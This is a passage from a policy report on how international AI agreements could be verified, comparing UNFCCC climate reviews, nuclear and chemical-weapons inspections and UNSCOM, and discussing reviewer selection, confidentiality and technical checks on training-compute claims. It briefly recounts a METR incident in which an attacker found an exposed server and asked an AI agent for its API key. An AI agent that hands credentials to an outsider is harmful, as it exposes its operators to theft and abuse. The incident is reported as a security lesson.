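| Within 1 month of receiving the draft | The country comments |
| Within 1 month of receiving the comments | The team completes the report for publication |

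Developing countries that need more time can take three months to comment. In every case, the team has at most 12 months from the start of the process.

The review team issues a recommendation if a country has broken a mandatory rule (one that uses "shall") and an encouragement if it hasn't followed a weaker one. UNFCCC's *Review Guidance for BTR Reviews* (2026) gives the example of a developing country that may use inventory data up to three years old but submits data that are four years old. The team should recommend newer data. If the data are three years old, the team should say nothing, even though other countries must submit newer data.

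The team must take the country's comments into account, but it remains responsible for the review report and does not need the country's approval. Other governments can then send written questions. The country answers them and gives a presentation at a session that anyone can watch online. A country that has not filed its own report a year after the deadline can still expect an invitation to the session.

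### What reviewers may not judge

Reviewers may not make political judgments or assess whether a country's pledge is ambitious enough, whether its domestic policies are adequate, or whether it gives enough support to others. The UNFCCC training manual *General and cross-cutting aspects for the technical expert review* tests trainees on which comments are allowed. A reviewer can write that the information needed to track a pledge is not transparent, but not that a proposed policy will fail to meet the target.

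These limits make it easier for governments to accept the review, but they also protect weak pledges, because a country that promised very little can receive an excellent review if it reports clearly on its pledge.

Some pledges depend on conditions, such as receiving foreign aid. According to UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026), many countries with such pledges do not describe the conditions. Reviewers can ask for a description, but only the country may judge whether the conditions were met. If it decides they were not met, reviewers normally do not assess its progress towards that target.

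This rule would cause trouble in an AI agreement. A government might pledge to limit training compute as long as its main rival does the same. Under the Paris approach, the government could declare that its rival had not met this condition, and the reviewers would have to accept the claim.

### The confidentiality code

A country can keep a figure out of its published inventory and can label as confidential anything it later gives the reviewers. The UNFCCC's *Information sensitivity, classification and handling procedures* (14 August 2025) governs what happens to this material.

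Only the country, not the secretariat or the reviewers, can designate information as confidential. The country should give its basis, such as a national law, but the UNFCCC training manual says reviewers may not review that basis. Decision 18/CMA.1, which the manual explains, contains no such rule, so the manual protects countries more than the decision does.

The reviewers can request a confidential figure, but the country can refuse. If it agrees, the safest way for it to share the figure is during a visit, when it can keep the documents and let the team read them under supervision, following its own security rules. The team takes nothing away, but may write a summary of the discussion that leaves out the secrets. In a centralised or desk review, the country has to send the information through the secretariat's electronic system.

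The secretariat confirms that it has received the material and promises in writing to protect it. It also records the material in a Confidential Assets Register, which lists the year, country, subject and category of information, but not the information itself. Only people who need the material for the review may see it, and reviewers lose access when the review ends. They may not copy it or save it to their own files. The code also covers conversations in public places and says printers should require a PIN.

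Every reviewer must sign an agreement declaring any conflict of interest. If a conflict emerges after the review has begun, the secretariat tries to move the reviewer to another team or another country. If it cannot, the reviewer can stay but must leave any discussion of confidential information. When a team cannot agree on a finding, it may consult lead reviewers from other teams, but it cannot show them the confidential evidence.

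The published report may not contain confidential information, and the duty to keep that information secret continues after the review. Even after 20 years, the secretariat will ask for the country's consent before releasing any of it. A reviewer who breaches the code immediately loses access to the country's information. Under the signed agreement, the reviewer is also removed from the review and banned from future ones. The code also mentions possible legal consequences but doesn't specify them.

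The code protects secrets better than it records disputes about them. The register covers material that a country handed over, but there is no list of requests that a country refused. The training manual tells reviewers to describe exactly what is missing and how the country explained it, so a refusal might still show in the published report, depending on how the team words its finding.

The agreement also forbids reviewers from discussing their findings with outsiders. This is unlikely to hide much in a climate review, but a reviewer reading job logs in an AI review might discover an undeclared training run. If the government had designated the logs as confidential, the team could probably report that the list of runs was incomplete, but not describe the undeclared run.

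### The first round

The first reports were due by the end of 2024, and 88 countries met the deadline. By 30 September 2025 the total had reached 110, according to UNFCCC's *BTR review newsletter* (2025). The share of countries that filed ranged from 97% in the group of Western European and other states to 38% in Africa.

By that date, teams had completed the review week for 40 reports, visiting 35 of the countries and reviewing the other five, including China, centrally. They had completed 32 of those weeks by the end of May, so on the ordinary timetable the resulting review reports should have been ready by the end of September. Only 11 review reports had been published. The longer deadlines for developing countries explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

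EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency* reports that 50 reviews were complete by the end of 2025. The number of reports had meanwhile risen to 129, according to *Transparency Outlook*, a presentation by a secretariat official (Jigme, 2026). That left 79 to review, and the secretariat had planned 32 of those reviews for early 2026.

Countries must file their second reports in December 2026. Reviewers are supposed to recommend improvements for the next report, but a country reviewed in the autumn may have to file its second report before it receives the final version of its first review.

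Four experienced reviewers, Hanle, Gillenwater and colleagues, predicted this congestion in *Challenges and Proposed Reforms to the UNFCCC Expert Review Process* (2019). They calculated that if every country filed on time, the system would need about three times as many experts as before, and the secretariat would need about 98 staff to coordinate the reviews, up from 25. They proposed paying the experts, at a total cost of about $4 million a year.

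The UNFCCC newsletter reports that more and more experts from developed countries were declining to take part in reviews because of limited funding and other work. In May 2026 the lead reviewers again asked governments to pay for their experts' participation and release them from their normal duties. The secretariat is also trying cheaper review methods. That month in Kigali, it held its first centralised review for a group of the least developed countries.

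Most of the published detail on the findings concerns gaps and weak methods. The newsletter lists needs that several countries shared, including better data collection, estimates of uncertainty, quality control and models for projecting emissions. The lead reviewers discussed reports that lacked required tables. Problems like these can hide a false figure, but the reviewers usually ask for a better report next time.

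### Whether review improves reports

Hanle and colleagues say they saw "material improvements" in countries' reports as a direct result of earlier UN reviews. They had worked in the system for years, so they were well placed to notice improvements but also inclined to value their own work. In the secretariat's survey, countries said the first Paris reviews had helped them find technical gaps and improve their methods. One country said that after talking to the review team, it knew "exactly how to implement the recommendations".

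This is reasonable evidence that reviews help officials who want to write a better report. It is weaker evidence of how much they help, because countries also improve with practice, and neither source compares reviewed reports with similar unreviewed ones. It provides almost no evidence about how reviews affect officials who want to deceive. A friendly discussion of methods would not improve the report of a ministry that had chosen the wrong number on purpose.

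Critics have also questioned whether different teams apply the same standards. Under the Kyoto Protocol, expert teams did much of the informal diplomacy of helping countries comply, which the treaty had assigned to a separate body. Huggins, a legal scholar at the University of New South Wales, argues that this raised doubts about the reliability and consistency of the process. The Paris system tries to reduce differences between teams through annual meetings of lead reviewers and a database of past issues. In May 2026 the lead reviewers agreed on guidance for eight problems, but not on how to consider progress using the indicators that countries choose for their own pledges, which is close to the main purpose of the review.

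*Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026), by the American climate think tank C2ES, reports that governments found some paragraphs of the rules ambiguous or even contradictory. Governments must review the rules by 2028. If they cannot agree on changes, the present rules will stay in force.

It is also unclear what should happen when a country ignores its reviewers. A compliance committee can consider "significant and persistent inconsistencies" between a country's report and the rules, but in May 2026 it was still working out the criteria. The committee exists to help countries comply and cannot punish them.

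### Why climate reviewers can redo the sums

Climate reviewers have an advantage that AI reviewers would mostly lack. They can recalculate many of the figures in an inventory using this formula:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data measure how much of something a country did, such as how much gas it burned. An emission factor is the amount of greenhouse gas released per unit of activity. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, publishes standard factors, and every country must follow its methods. The standard factor for natural gas is 56.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule of energy, so a country that burned a million terajoules should report about 56 million tonnes. If it reports 40 million, the reviewers know something is wrong before they ask any questions.

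Reviewers can also test the activity data. Under the rules, countries should compare their estimate of emissions from fuel with a second estimate, which starts from the fuel they produced and imported, subtracts exports, and adjusts for changes in stocks. Other countries' customs records provide a check on the trade figures.

Reviewers with confidential access can see data that these public sources lack. Making a tonne of adipic acid produces about 300 kilograms of nitrous oxide unless the factory destroys the gas. A reviewer who learns in confidence that a country's only adipic acid factory made 100,000 tonnes can expect about 30,000 tonnes of nitrous oxide. If the inventory shows much less, the reviewer can ask for the records of the equipment that destroys the gas.

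For training compute, the nearest equivalent is:

training compute = number of chips × running time × maximum speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that the training run achieves. The first two terms resemble activity data, and the last two together resemble an emission factor. But the carbon in a fuel varies little, while utilisation depends on the developer's software and can change from one run to the next. If 50,000 chips, each with a maximum speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run for 60 days, they perform about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations at 30% utilisation and about 1.2 × 10²⁶ at 45%. Only the second figure is above a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The reviewers would need the developer's own logs to know which figure is right.

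Capabilities and safeguards have no formula at all, so reviewers would have to test the model and the controls, or examine somebody else's tests.

Climate reviewers also have help in checking that a report is complete. The IPCC's methods list the kinds of emission sources a country should consider, and a country with no number for a source must enter a notation key. "NO" means the activity does not occur there, and "NE" means the country has made no estimate. A country can use "NE" for a source too small to matter only if it shows that the source is likely to emit less than 0.05% of the national total or 500,000 tonnes, whichever is lower. All such sources together must emit less than 0.1% of the national total.

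A national AI report could borrow this idea. Its form might have lines for training runs on domestic computers, runs abroad, models used only internally and military models. A government would have to enter a figure, "none" or "confidential" on every line. Entering "none" would commit it to a claim that could be checked, which leaving a blank would not. But the form would not reveal an undercount, such as four runs reported when there were five.

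### Peer review in private

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, governments review one another. Each member reports on the safety of its civil nuclear power plants. The other members read the report, send written questions and discuss the answers in groups of countries at a review meeting, normally held every three years. The convention does not provide for an independent team to visit the plants.

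Article 27 leaves intact each country's secrecy laws on commercial secrets, intellectual property, personal data, national security and the physical protection of nuclear sites. When a country shares protected information, the others must respect its confidentiality and use it only for the purpose for which the country provided it. The debates about the reports are confidential too. Afterwards, the members publish a document on the issues they discussed and their conclusions, which they must adopt by consensus.

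Privacy lets a regulator admit a problem to people who run similar plants without the press reporting it. It also means outsiders learn little about how well any one country answered. Paris reviews are almost the reverse, since the evidence can be confidential but the team's report on each country and other governments' questions are public.

The nuclear meetings also depend heavily on what each country chooses to report. Japan had taken part in four before the Fukushima accident in 2011. Nobody can count the accidents the meetings may have prevented, but asking questions about a report is a poor substitute for examining a plant.

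Peer review would be harder for AI because the countries reviewing each other are rivals. Nuclear regulators all want to avoid accidents, and a competitor gains little from learning how another country protects a reactor from flooding. An American official who reviewed evidence about a Chinese training run would learn something valuable to the United States, even if a rule like Article 27 allowed its use only for the review. Governments might still discuss AI incidents and near misses in private meetings, where they have more to gain from each other's experience and can leave out the details of the model.

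### What would transfer to AI

Much of the Paris procedure could work for AI reports with small changes. A fixed timetable would provide the routine questioning that the whaling commission lacked. A rule requiring lead reviewers from two groups of countries could put an American and a Chinese expert in charge of the same team. The country under review could still comment on the review without being able to veto it, and reviewers could still be barred from judging whether a pledge is ambitious enough. They could nevertheless test whether a safeguard works, as long as the government has claimed that it does.

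Supervised reading is especially useful because a developer could show reviewers its job logs on its own computer, in its own building, and they could compare the logs with the published claim without taking a copy. The reviewers would still remember what they read. That matters little if the secret is a factory's annual production, but a short description of a new training method could be worth a great deal to a competitor. A ban from future reviews would do little to deter a reviewer from selling it.

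Reviews of AI reports would have to be faster than climate reviews. WRI's *Technical Details* notes that a climate report filed in 2024 covers emissions up to 2022. The review can take up to a year, so its findings can arrive about three years after the emissions. Emissions from 2022 still matter in 2025, but an AI model from 2022 would be long obsolete, and its developer might have trained several more capable ones.

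Voluntary access is the part of the Paris process that would work least well for AI reports. When a government withholds confidential data in a climate review, the team can still use fuel statistics, standard emission factors and sometimes atmospheric measurements. In an AI review, the withheld logs or test transcripts may be the only good evidence for a claim. A government could show the team only the records that supported its report, and none of the team's checks would find a problem.

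An AI agreement could keep the right to refuse, but if a government would not show the evidence for a claim, the reviewers would publish the claim as unconfirmed and list the refused request. The government could keep its secret but would not get credit for a successful review. For a few basic facts, such as the existence of large data centres, the parties might agree in advance to compulsory access, as some inspection regimes do.

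Better protection for secrets would make it harder for governments to use secrecy as an excuse, because a refusal to show logs is stronger evidence of a hidden training run when fewer honest governments refuse. For example, if 10 of 100 governments are hiding a run and always refuse, and 30% of the 90 honest ones also refuse because they fear leaks, only about a quarter of the 37 refusals come from governments that are hiding a run. If better protection cuts the refusal rate among the honest governments to 10%, there are 19 refusals, and more than half come from governments that are hiding a run.

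## Choosing reviewers and protecting what they see

An honest government will decide whether to open its records partly based on who the reviewers are. Most people who know how to train a frontier model work, or used to work, for the companies under review. Without any of them, a review team could miss a doctored log, but filling the team with them would leave it judging former colleagues, rivals and possible future employers.

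### Who could serve

A reviewer from a rival state has a strong motive to look hard, and that state is more likely to believe a favourable finding signed by one of its own citizens. But the reviewer could take home whatever they learned. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this risk in its challenge inspections, which one member can demand of another. Part X of its verification rules, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, bars citizens of both countries from the inspection team. The state that demanded the inspection can still send an observer, who may contact that state's embassy throughout.

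Under the same rule, if the United States demanded an AI review of China, or China demanded one of the United States, the experts would have to come from other countries. Both sides could accept neutral experts more easily, but few of them have trained a frontier model, and those who have probably did so for a company in one of the two countries. Citizenship is also a poor guide to loyalty. A Canadian who spent five years at an American developer and still holds its shares has more at stake than an American professor who never worked for one.

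Government institutes have staff with security clearances, and some have relevant experience. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024 for their potential to help spread nuclear weapons. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more expertise in evaluating frontier models than any other part of the government. But institutes have to follow government orders, and in June 2026 officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluation reports. China has no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risks, so a system built on national institutes would start out unbalanced.

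Private evaluators may know the most. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a risk assessment (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). It could do so because the companies agreed, and a company that disliked the findings could refuse next time.

A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It assigns the review to officials of a new international agency. They would run their tests at the agency's facilities or at data centres it monitors. Member states could receive a summary, but would need the owner's agreement to access models they had not trained. Permanent staff are probably the best people to hold secrets, because they have only one employer and would risk their careers by leaking, but the agency would still have to recruit many of them from AI companies.

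### UNSCOM's borrowed technicians

An expert on loan from a government may still be working for it. The UN created its Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. UNSCOM relied on member governments for much of its technical help.

Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N*, used US officials and documents to describe how US intelligence used UNSCOM's remote monitoring system to spy on the Iraqi military. The system grew to cover more than 300 Iraqi sites. At first inspectors drove out to collect the camera tapes, but in March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations. The American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. The messages generally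 had nothing to do with banned weapons. The US government did not tell Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM at the time, or his successor, Richard Butler.

Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi agents were always taking the relay stations apart and should have noticed the antennas. Butler reportedly told associates that he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers" if the story was true.

UNSCOM's leaders did know about a separate operation, in which inspectors used scanners carried in backpacks to listen to the Iraqi units that were hiding weapons. TIME reports that the scanners came from Israeli intelligence. In a press report reposted by Global Policy Forum, former inspector Scott Ritter said the United States took over the eavesdropping in March 1998. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* explains that Washington gave UNSCOM the intercepts relevant to disarmament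 and kept the rest. Newspapers reported that information from the operation helped the United States choose targets for air strikes that December.

These disclosures appeared in newspapers in January 1999, after Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring that October, so they did not drive the inspectors out. But they gave Iraq evidence for its long-standing accusation that the inspectors were spying. Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished. Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that a UN panel advised the commission to use UN employees instead of experts on loan wherever possible. The Security Council set up a successor in December 1999, but Ritter (2000) noted in *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* that six months later Iraq had gone 18 months without inspectors.

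American officials had considered the risk of discrediting arms inspections and accepted it. Any government with a citizen on a review team could reason the same way, because it would keep all the intelligence while the damage would be shared among all members. A State Department spokesman said Iraq set no precedent because other arms control arrangements are voluntary. Voluntary participation makes the risk more worrying for AI, because a state that found a hidden antenna could leave the agreement.

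A rule about inspectors' citizenship would not have stopped the technicians. The general rules in the chemical weapons treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allow a host to examine the inspectors' equipment when it arrives and exclude anything that does not match the approved description. But if Gellman's account is right, the Iraqis handled the relays and missed the antennas. An AI review body could deliver ten identical computers and let the host choose nine at random to take apart completely. If one of the ten had been rigged, there would be only a 10% chance that it was the one left in use.

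### Outside interests, cooling-off and pay

A company can influence a reviewer as strongly as a government can. A reviewer who owns shares in the company under review gains from a favourable finding, and one who owns shares in a competitor may gain from an unfavourable one. The chemical weapons treaty bars inspectors from doing business for personal profit in the country they are inspecting, but a similar rule would not stop an AI reviewer from advising a competitor at home. Public prediction markets are a newer temptation, and METR warns its staff about forecasting on topics where they may have inside knowledge.

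An AI review body should probably ban reviewers from holding shares in, consulting for or betting on any frontier developer, not just the one under review. It should also replace a reviewer whose conflict of interest emerges late, whereas the Paris code sometimes lets such a reviewer stay.

Written rules protect reviewers as well. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because Burns had once worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with the company at the time, so outsiders could not easily tell whether it was worried about bias or acting on a grudge. A published rule on how long a director must have been out of the industry would have settled whether Burns was eligible before anyone was hired.

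Such a gap is called a cooling-off period. It makes reviewers' knowledge less current, because an engineer who left a developer three years ago may never have used its current training methods. One compromise would bar engineers from reviewing their former employer for two years but let them review other companies sooner, once they had sold their shares.

A second cooling-off period could follow the review. Under the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. Such an agreement would stop reviewers from disclosing what they know, but a reviewer who joined a competitor could still use it to steer research away from a dead end without explaining why. Banning reviewers from working for any developer for a year would help, though some training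 methods may stay valuable for longer.

Few good engineers would accept such a ban without pay. Suppose the review body employs 60 reviewers at $500,000 a year, and each serves three years and then takes a paid year off. The salaries would cost $30 million a year, and the 20 people on leave at any time would add another $10 million. That is ten times what Hanle and colleagues estimated for paying the experts who review climate reports. The money should come from fixed contributions by all members, so that no government or company can cut a reviewer's pay after a bad finding.

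### A state's veto over named reviewers

A government will want to reject reviewers it suspects of spying, and existing treaties allow this. They differ on what happens if the government does not answer, as the model nuclear agreements in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) show. Under the older text, a state has 30 days to answer, and the IAEA may appoint only inspectors whom the state has accepted. Under the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access, the appointment stands unless the state rejects the inspector within three months, so a state can no longer block an inspector by not answering.

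Under the chemical weapons treaty, too, a state accepts a proposed inspector if it does not object within 30 days. It can object later, but once it has received notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from the team for that inspection. If rejections leave too few inspectors, the head of the OPCW refers the problem to its Executive Council.

A lawful veto over inspectors can deprive an agency of expertise. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its approval of several inspectors whom the IAEA (2023) ranked among its most experienced, with unique knowledge of uranium enrichment. Together with one earlier withdrawal, this removed about a third of the core group, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran withdraws further IAEA inspector designations*. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, called this "unprecedented", although Arms Control Today's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* notes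 that states are permitted to reject inspectors.

Any limit on vetoes should apply within each speciality, for example one reviewer in every three. If the limit applied only to the whole list, and only six of an AI review body's 40 reviewers had trained a frontier model, a government could reject those six (15% of the list) and face a team that could not interpret a training log. The review body could also publish how many reviewers each government had rejected and in which fields, without naming the reviewers.

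### Managed access

Even a trusted reviewer should not see everything. Managed access rules let inspectors check one fact at a site while unrelated secrets stay covered. A state can request managed access under Article 7 of the Additional Protocol for several reasons, including to protect commercially sensitive information. But the arrangements must still let the IAEA do what it needs to give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

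The chemical weapons treaty gives more practical detail. During a challenge inspection, the host can:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- put covers over equipment and displays
- log off computers
- limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain listed chemicals
- let inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

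In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that what it covered is unrelated to the suspicion. It might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

Some of these measures would suit AI. The equivalent of limited sample analysis is a program that searches a developer's job log and reports only whether any job used more than a set number of chips. Random choice could also work if reviewers read the job records for each server hall they chose. If an undeclared run used ten of a data centre's 200 halls, reviewers who chose 20 halls would have about a 66% chance of picking at least one of the ten. If the run used one hall, the chance would be 10%.

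Logging off the computers would defeat the purpose of an AI review, because they hold the evidence. At a chemical plant, the evidence is in the pipes and tanks, so the computers can usually stay logged off.

Evidence can also disappear faster in an AI inspection than in a chemical one. A challenge inspection can begin as late as 108 hours after the team enters the country. Chemical residues may survive that long, and within 12 hours of the team's arrival the host must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. But trained weights can leave the site over a network, and an administrator can delete a log in seconds. An AI agreement would need the developer to file a cryptographic commitment to its logs on the day it received notice or, better, every day.

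Under the OPCW's confidentiality annex, inspectors may request only the information they need and may not record unrelated information they come across. Documents needed only for one plant can be kept locked up there. OPCW staff see confidential material only on a need-to-know basis, and files should, where possible, avoid directly identifying the plant.

The OPCW's penalties for leaks would need to be adapted for AI. Inspectors have diplomatic immunity, which the head of the OPCW may waive after a serious breach, but the organisation is not liable for leaks by its staff. A chemical company might accept that, but an AI developer that lost a training method worth hundreds of millions of dollars would want compensation, so members might have to pay into a fund.

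National law must also let companies show secrets to foreign reviewers. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Access by representatives of the International Atomic Energy Agency* requires licensed nuclear companies to give access to IAEA representatives who have the regulator's written authorisation. AI developers would need a similar rule, or their lawyers might advise them to refuse access.

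### Reading rooms, terminals and remote access

A developer could show reviewers its records in a supervised reading room, much as governments can during Paris review visits. It could set up a supervised terminal, an offline computer that lets reviewers search the records with approved tools and logs every query. Or it could give reviewers remote access from their own offices.

| Arrangement | What it exposes | What it stops a reviewer from doing |
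|---|---|---|
| Reading room | What reviewers remember or write in their notes | Copying documents, searching long records, running tests |
| Supervised terminal | More, because reviewers can search and combine records | Taking out results without approval, using tools the developer has not approved |
| Remote access | Everything the account can open, including to someone who steals the login or photographs the screen | Inspecting the machines, or being sure that the system at the other end is the real one |

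A reading room suits short documents but is impractical for job logs. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each line would get through 14,400 lines in a 40-hour week, less than 1% of a log with two million lines. For logs, reviewers need a terminal with a search tool. Remote access suits long tests of a model, for which evaluators need their own software and perhaps several weeks. Confidential computing could eventually reduce what each arrangement exposes.

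The developer also learns what the reviewers suspect by supervising them. If they search for jobs from one week in March, the supervisor knows that week interests them. Reviewers could hide which week they care about by also searching several others chosen at random. The daily commitments would show whether anyone had altered the logs afterwards.

### How METR guards secrets

METR described its precautions in February 2026. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted within the organisation, and begins document and chat channel names with the level. Documents cannot go to outsiders unless someone has explicitly marked them for sharing. When a developer provides an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call the developer the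 "playful-panda lab".

At METR, only the researchers evaluating a model can generate or read its output. They also work on a separate, secret copy of the testing code so that other colleagues cannot learn about the model from changes to the shared version.

People leak secrets in conversation too. New staff at METR practice answering questions from a colleague who tries to draw information out of them. One lesson is that a denial can give something away. If an evaluator always says no when it has no access to a company's new model, listeners can infer from a "no comment" that it does have access. METR also warns about calendar entries that appear on screens outside meeting rooms, and it keeps a log of slips and near misses.

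Despite these precautions, two security incidents occurred within the next three months, and METR (2026) disclosed them on 31 August. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had meant the server to require a Google login, but a flaw in its AI-written software silently turned the login off. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, the code that lets a program use a company's models. Over three weeks, the attacker's use of public models came to about $600,000.

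METR was slow to notice because its own tests use models heavily and often produce strange errors. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so METR had no spending limit and no bill that might have alerted it. Free credits are therefore a security problem as well as a possible conflict of interest.

In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models began probing METR's public systems and trying to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database query tool through its public website. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but someone had mistakenly included some output from sensitive models. METR took the tool offline after the attack began, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw.

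The attackers had also probed the tool, but METR believes they took no sensitive data. To take any, they would have had to find the flaw, locate the right transcripts and download them without triggering an error message. METR's conclusion is reasonable given the records, but it is METR's own judgment. Six confidentiality levels had not protected data that someone put in the wrong database. METR has since separated its public systems from its internal ones and hired a head of security.

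### Why a reviewer is a richer target

A thief who breaks into a reviewer's systems may get secrets from several developers instead of one, and can compare them. If two developers tried the same training method and only one succeeded, the difference between their records could be worth more than either record alone. Reviewers may also have less money for security than the developers they review.

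Thieves can also target the tools that evaluators use. Brinsa (2026), in *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing*, reports that an intruder obtained 29 keys in October through an inactive account at Comet, which runs a platform for testing AI applications.

Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of having their secrets stolen in a given year. On average, thieves would steal 0.1 sets of secrets a year. If a review body holds copies of all five sets and has a 4% chance of a break-in, it adds 0.2 to that average, tripling the expected loss. Splitting the copies among five separate teams, each with the same 4% risk, makes it very unlikely that a thief gets everything. But the average loss stays the same, and the chance of a break-in at one or more teams rises to about 18%.

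Holding less material at the review body reduces both the average loss and the worst-case loss. If developers keep the records and reviewers take away only short notes, a thief who breaks into the review body gets only the notes. Having a separate team for each company would still help, because people remember what they read, but a team that sees only one company cannot notice that two companies claim the same chips. A small group could check for this using only chip serial numbers and dates, without seeing how anyone trained a model.

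## Checking claims about training runs

Reviewers can begin checking a training run by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and running time. Suppose a developer's records show 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running for 90 days at 35% utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds, so:

training compute ≈ 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

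Reviewers can make a second estimate from the model's size and the amount of text it trained on. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) multiplied by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). For each token, the computer needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 4 × 10¹¹ parameters and 1.1 × 10¹⁴ training tokens would need about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is within about 3% of the first estimate.

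Reviewers can also look at the electricity bill. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the data centre needs 140 megawatts (MW) and uses about 300 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. The bill doesn't show what the chips computed, but it would be much lower if they had been idle most of that time.

If the government reports the run as 10²⁶ FLOP, 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP remains unexplained, enough for another run above a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Alternatively, all the chips may have worked on the declared run for 90 days, but at 13% utilisation instead of 35%.

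There are several innocent explanations:

- The developer used only about 37,000 of the chips for this run and served customers with the rest.
- Chips failed, and the developer repeated work from an earlier saved copy of the model but left the repeated work out of its figure.
- The model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each token. With 1.5 × 10¹¹ in use at a time, the second formula gives about 10²⁶ FLOP.
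- The reviewers used the wrong peak speed. Nvidia's A100 chip can do 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit numbers, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

Reviewers can test each explanation. If the other chips were serving customers, there should be matching network traffic and revenue. If there were failures, the job log should show restarts. The mixture of experts would explain the low result from the second formula, but reviewers would still need to know why 100,000 chips took 90 days to do so little computation.

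### Documents and interviews

The simplest evidence is purchase orders, job logs and the memories of the people who ran the training. Reviewers could ask three engineers separately when the run last stopped and why, then compare their answers with the log. An engineer who has memorised the official compute figure may not have prepared an answer about a network fault in the fifth week.

Interviews need no new technology, so reviewers could use them now. They mainly take staff time. They can expose training methods if an engineer says too much, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests limiting the questions to a narrow scope that both sides agree on beforehand. Interviews work less well if only a few loyal people know about a false figure. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments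 could abuse them.

### Fixing the logs

A developer that files a cryptographic commitment to each record in its logs can let reviewers check a random sample instead of the whole log. If a share p of the records is false and the reviewers check k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching a developer that misreported 0.1% of its records. The total number of records makes almost no difference. The calculation assumes that reviewers can recognise a false record, for example by comparing it with a bill or repeating the computation.

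This method is cheap, works today and reveals only the records that reviewers open, but a developer could still commit to a false log. One remedy is for software to record the training as it runs. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that automatically signs and fingerprints the data, settings and finished model, although so far it handles only small tasks with tables and images.

A stronger remedy would build the recording into the chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes built-in software that would occasionally log a fingerprint of the weights in a chip's memory. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to explain each fingerprint by producing the record of a declared training run. This plan would be hard to apply to hundreds of thousands of the chips sold by 2023, because many lacked the necessary security features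 and governments might not be able to find them.

Cankaya and colleagues would place the recorder on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It would fingerprint all the data that enters or leaves and send the reviewers only the fingerprints. An optical splitter, which copies the light in a fibre, would let the developer see exactly what the reviewers receive. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to take a few months to build a demonstration device. The device would make it harder to get the results of hidden work out of the building unnoticed, but it would not detect the work itself. Someone would still have to guard the doors, since an employee could carry a model out on a disk.

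### Repeating part of the training

Reviewers can test a training record by repeating some of the training. Shavit made this the centre of the 2023 scheme, and Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked out how to do it and tested it on small language models. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Before training, the developer commits to a random number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data.
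2. During training, it regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights.
3. Afterwards, it gives the reviewers a transcript containing the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
4. The reviewers pick some segments of the run, repeat the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

The two results never match exactly, because of tiny variations in how chips do arithmetic. The reviewers therefore compare the mismatch with how far the weights moved during the segment:

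error = distance between the two results ÷ average distance of the two results from the starting checkpoint

The segment passes if the error is below an agreed limit.

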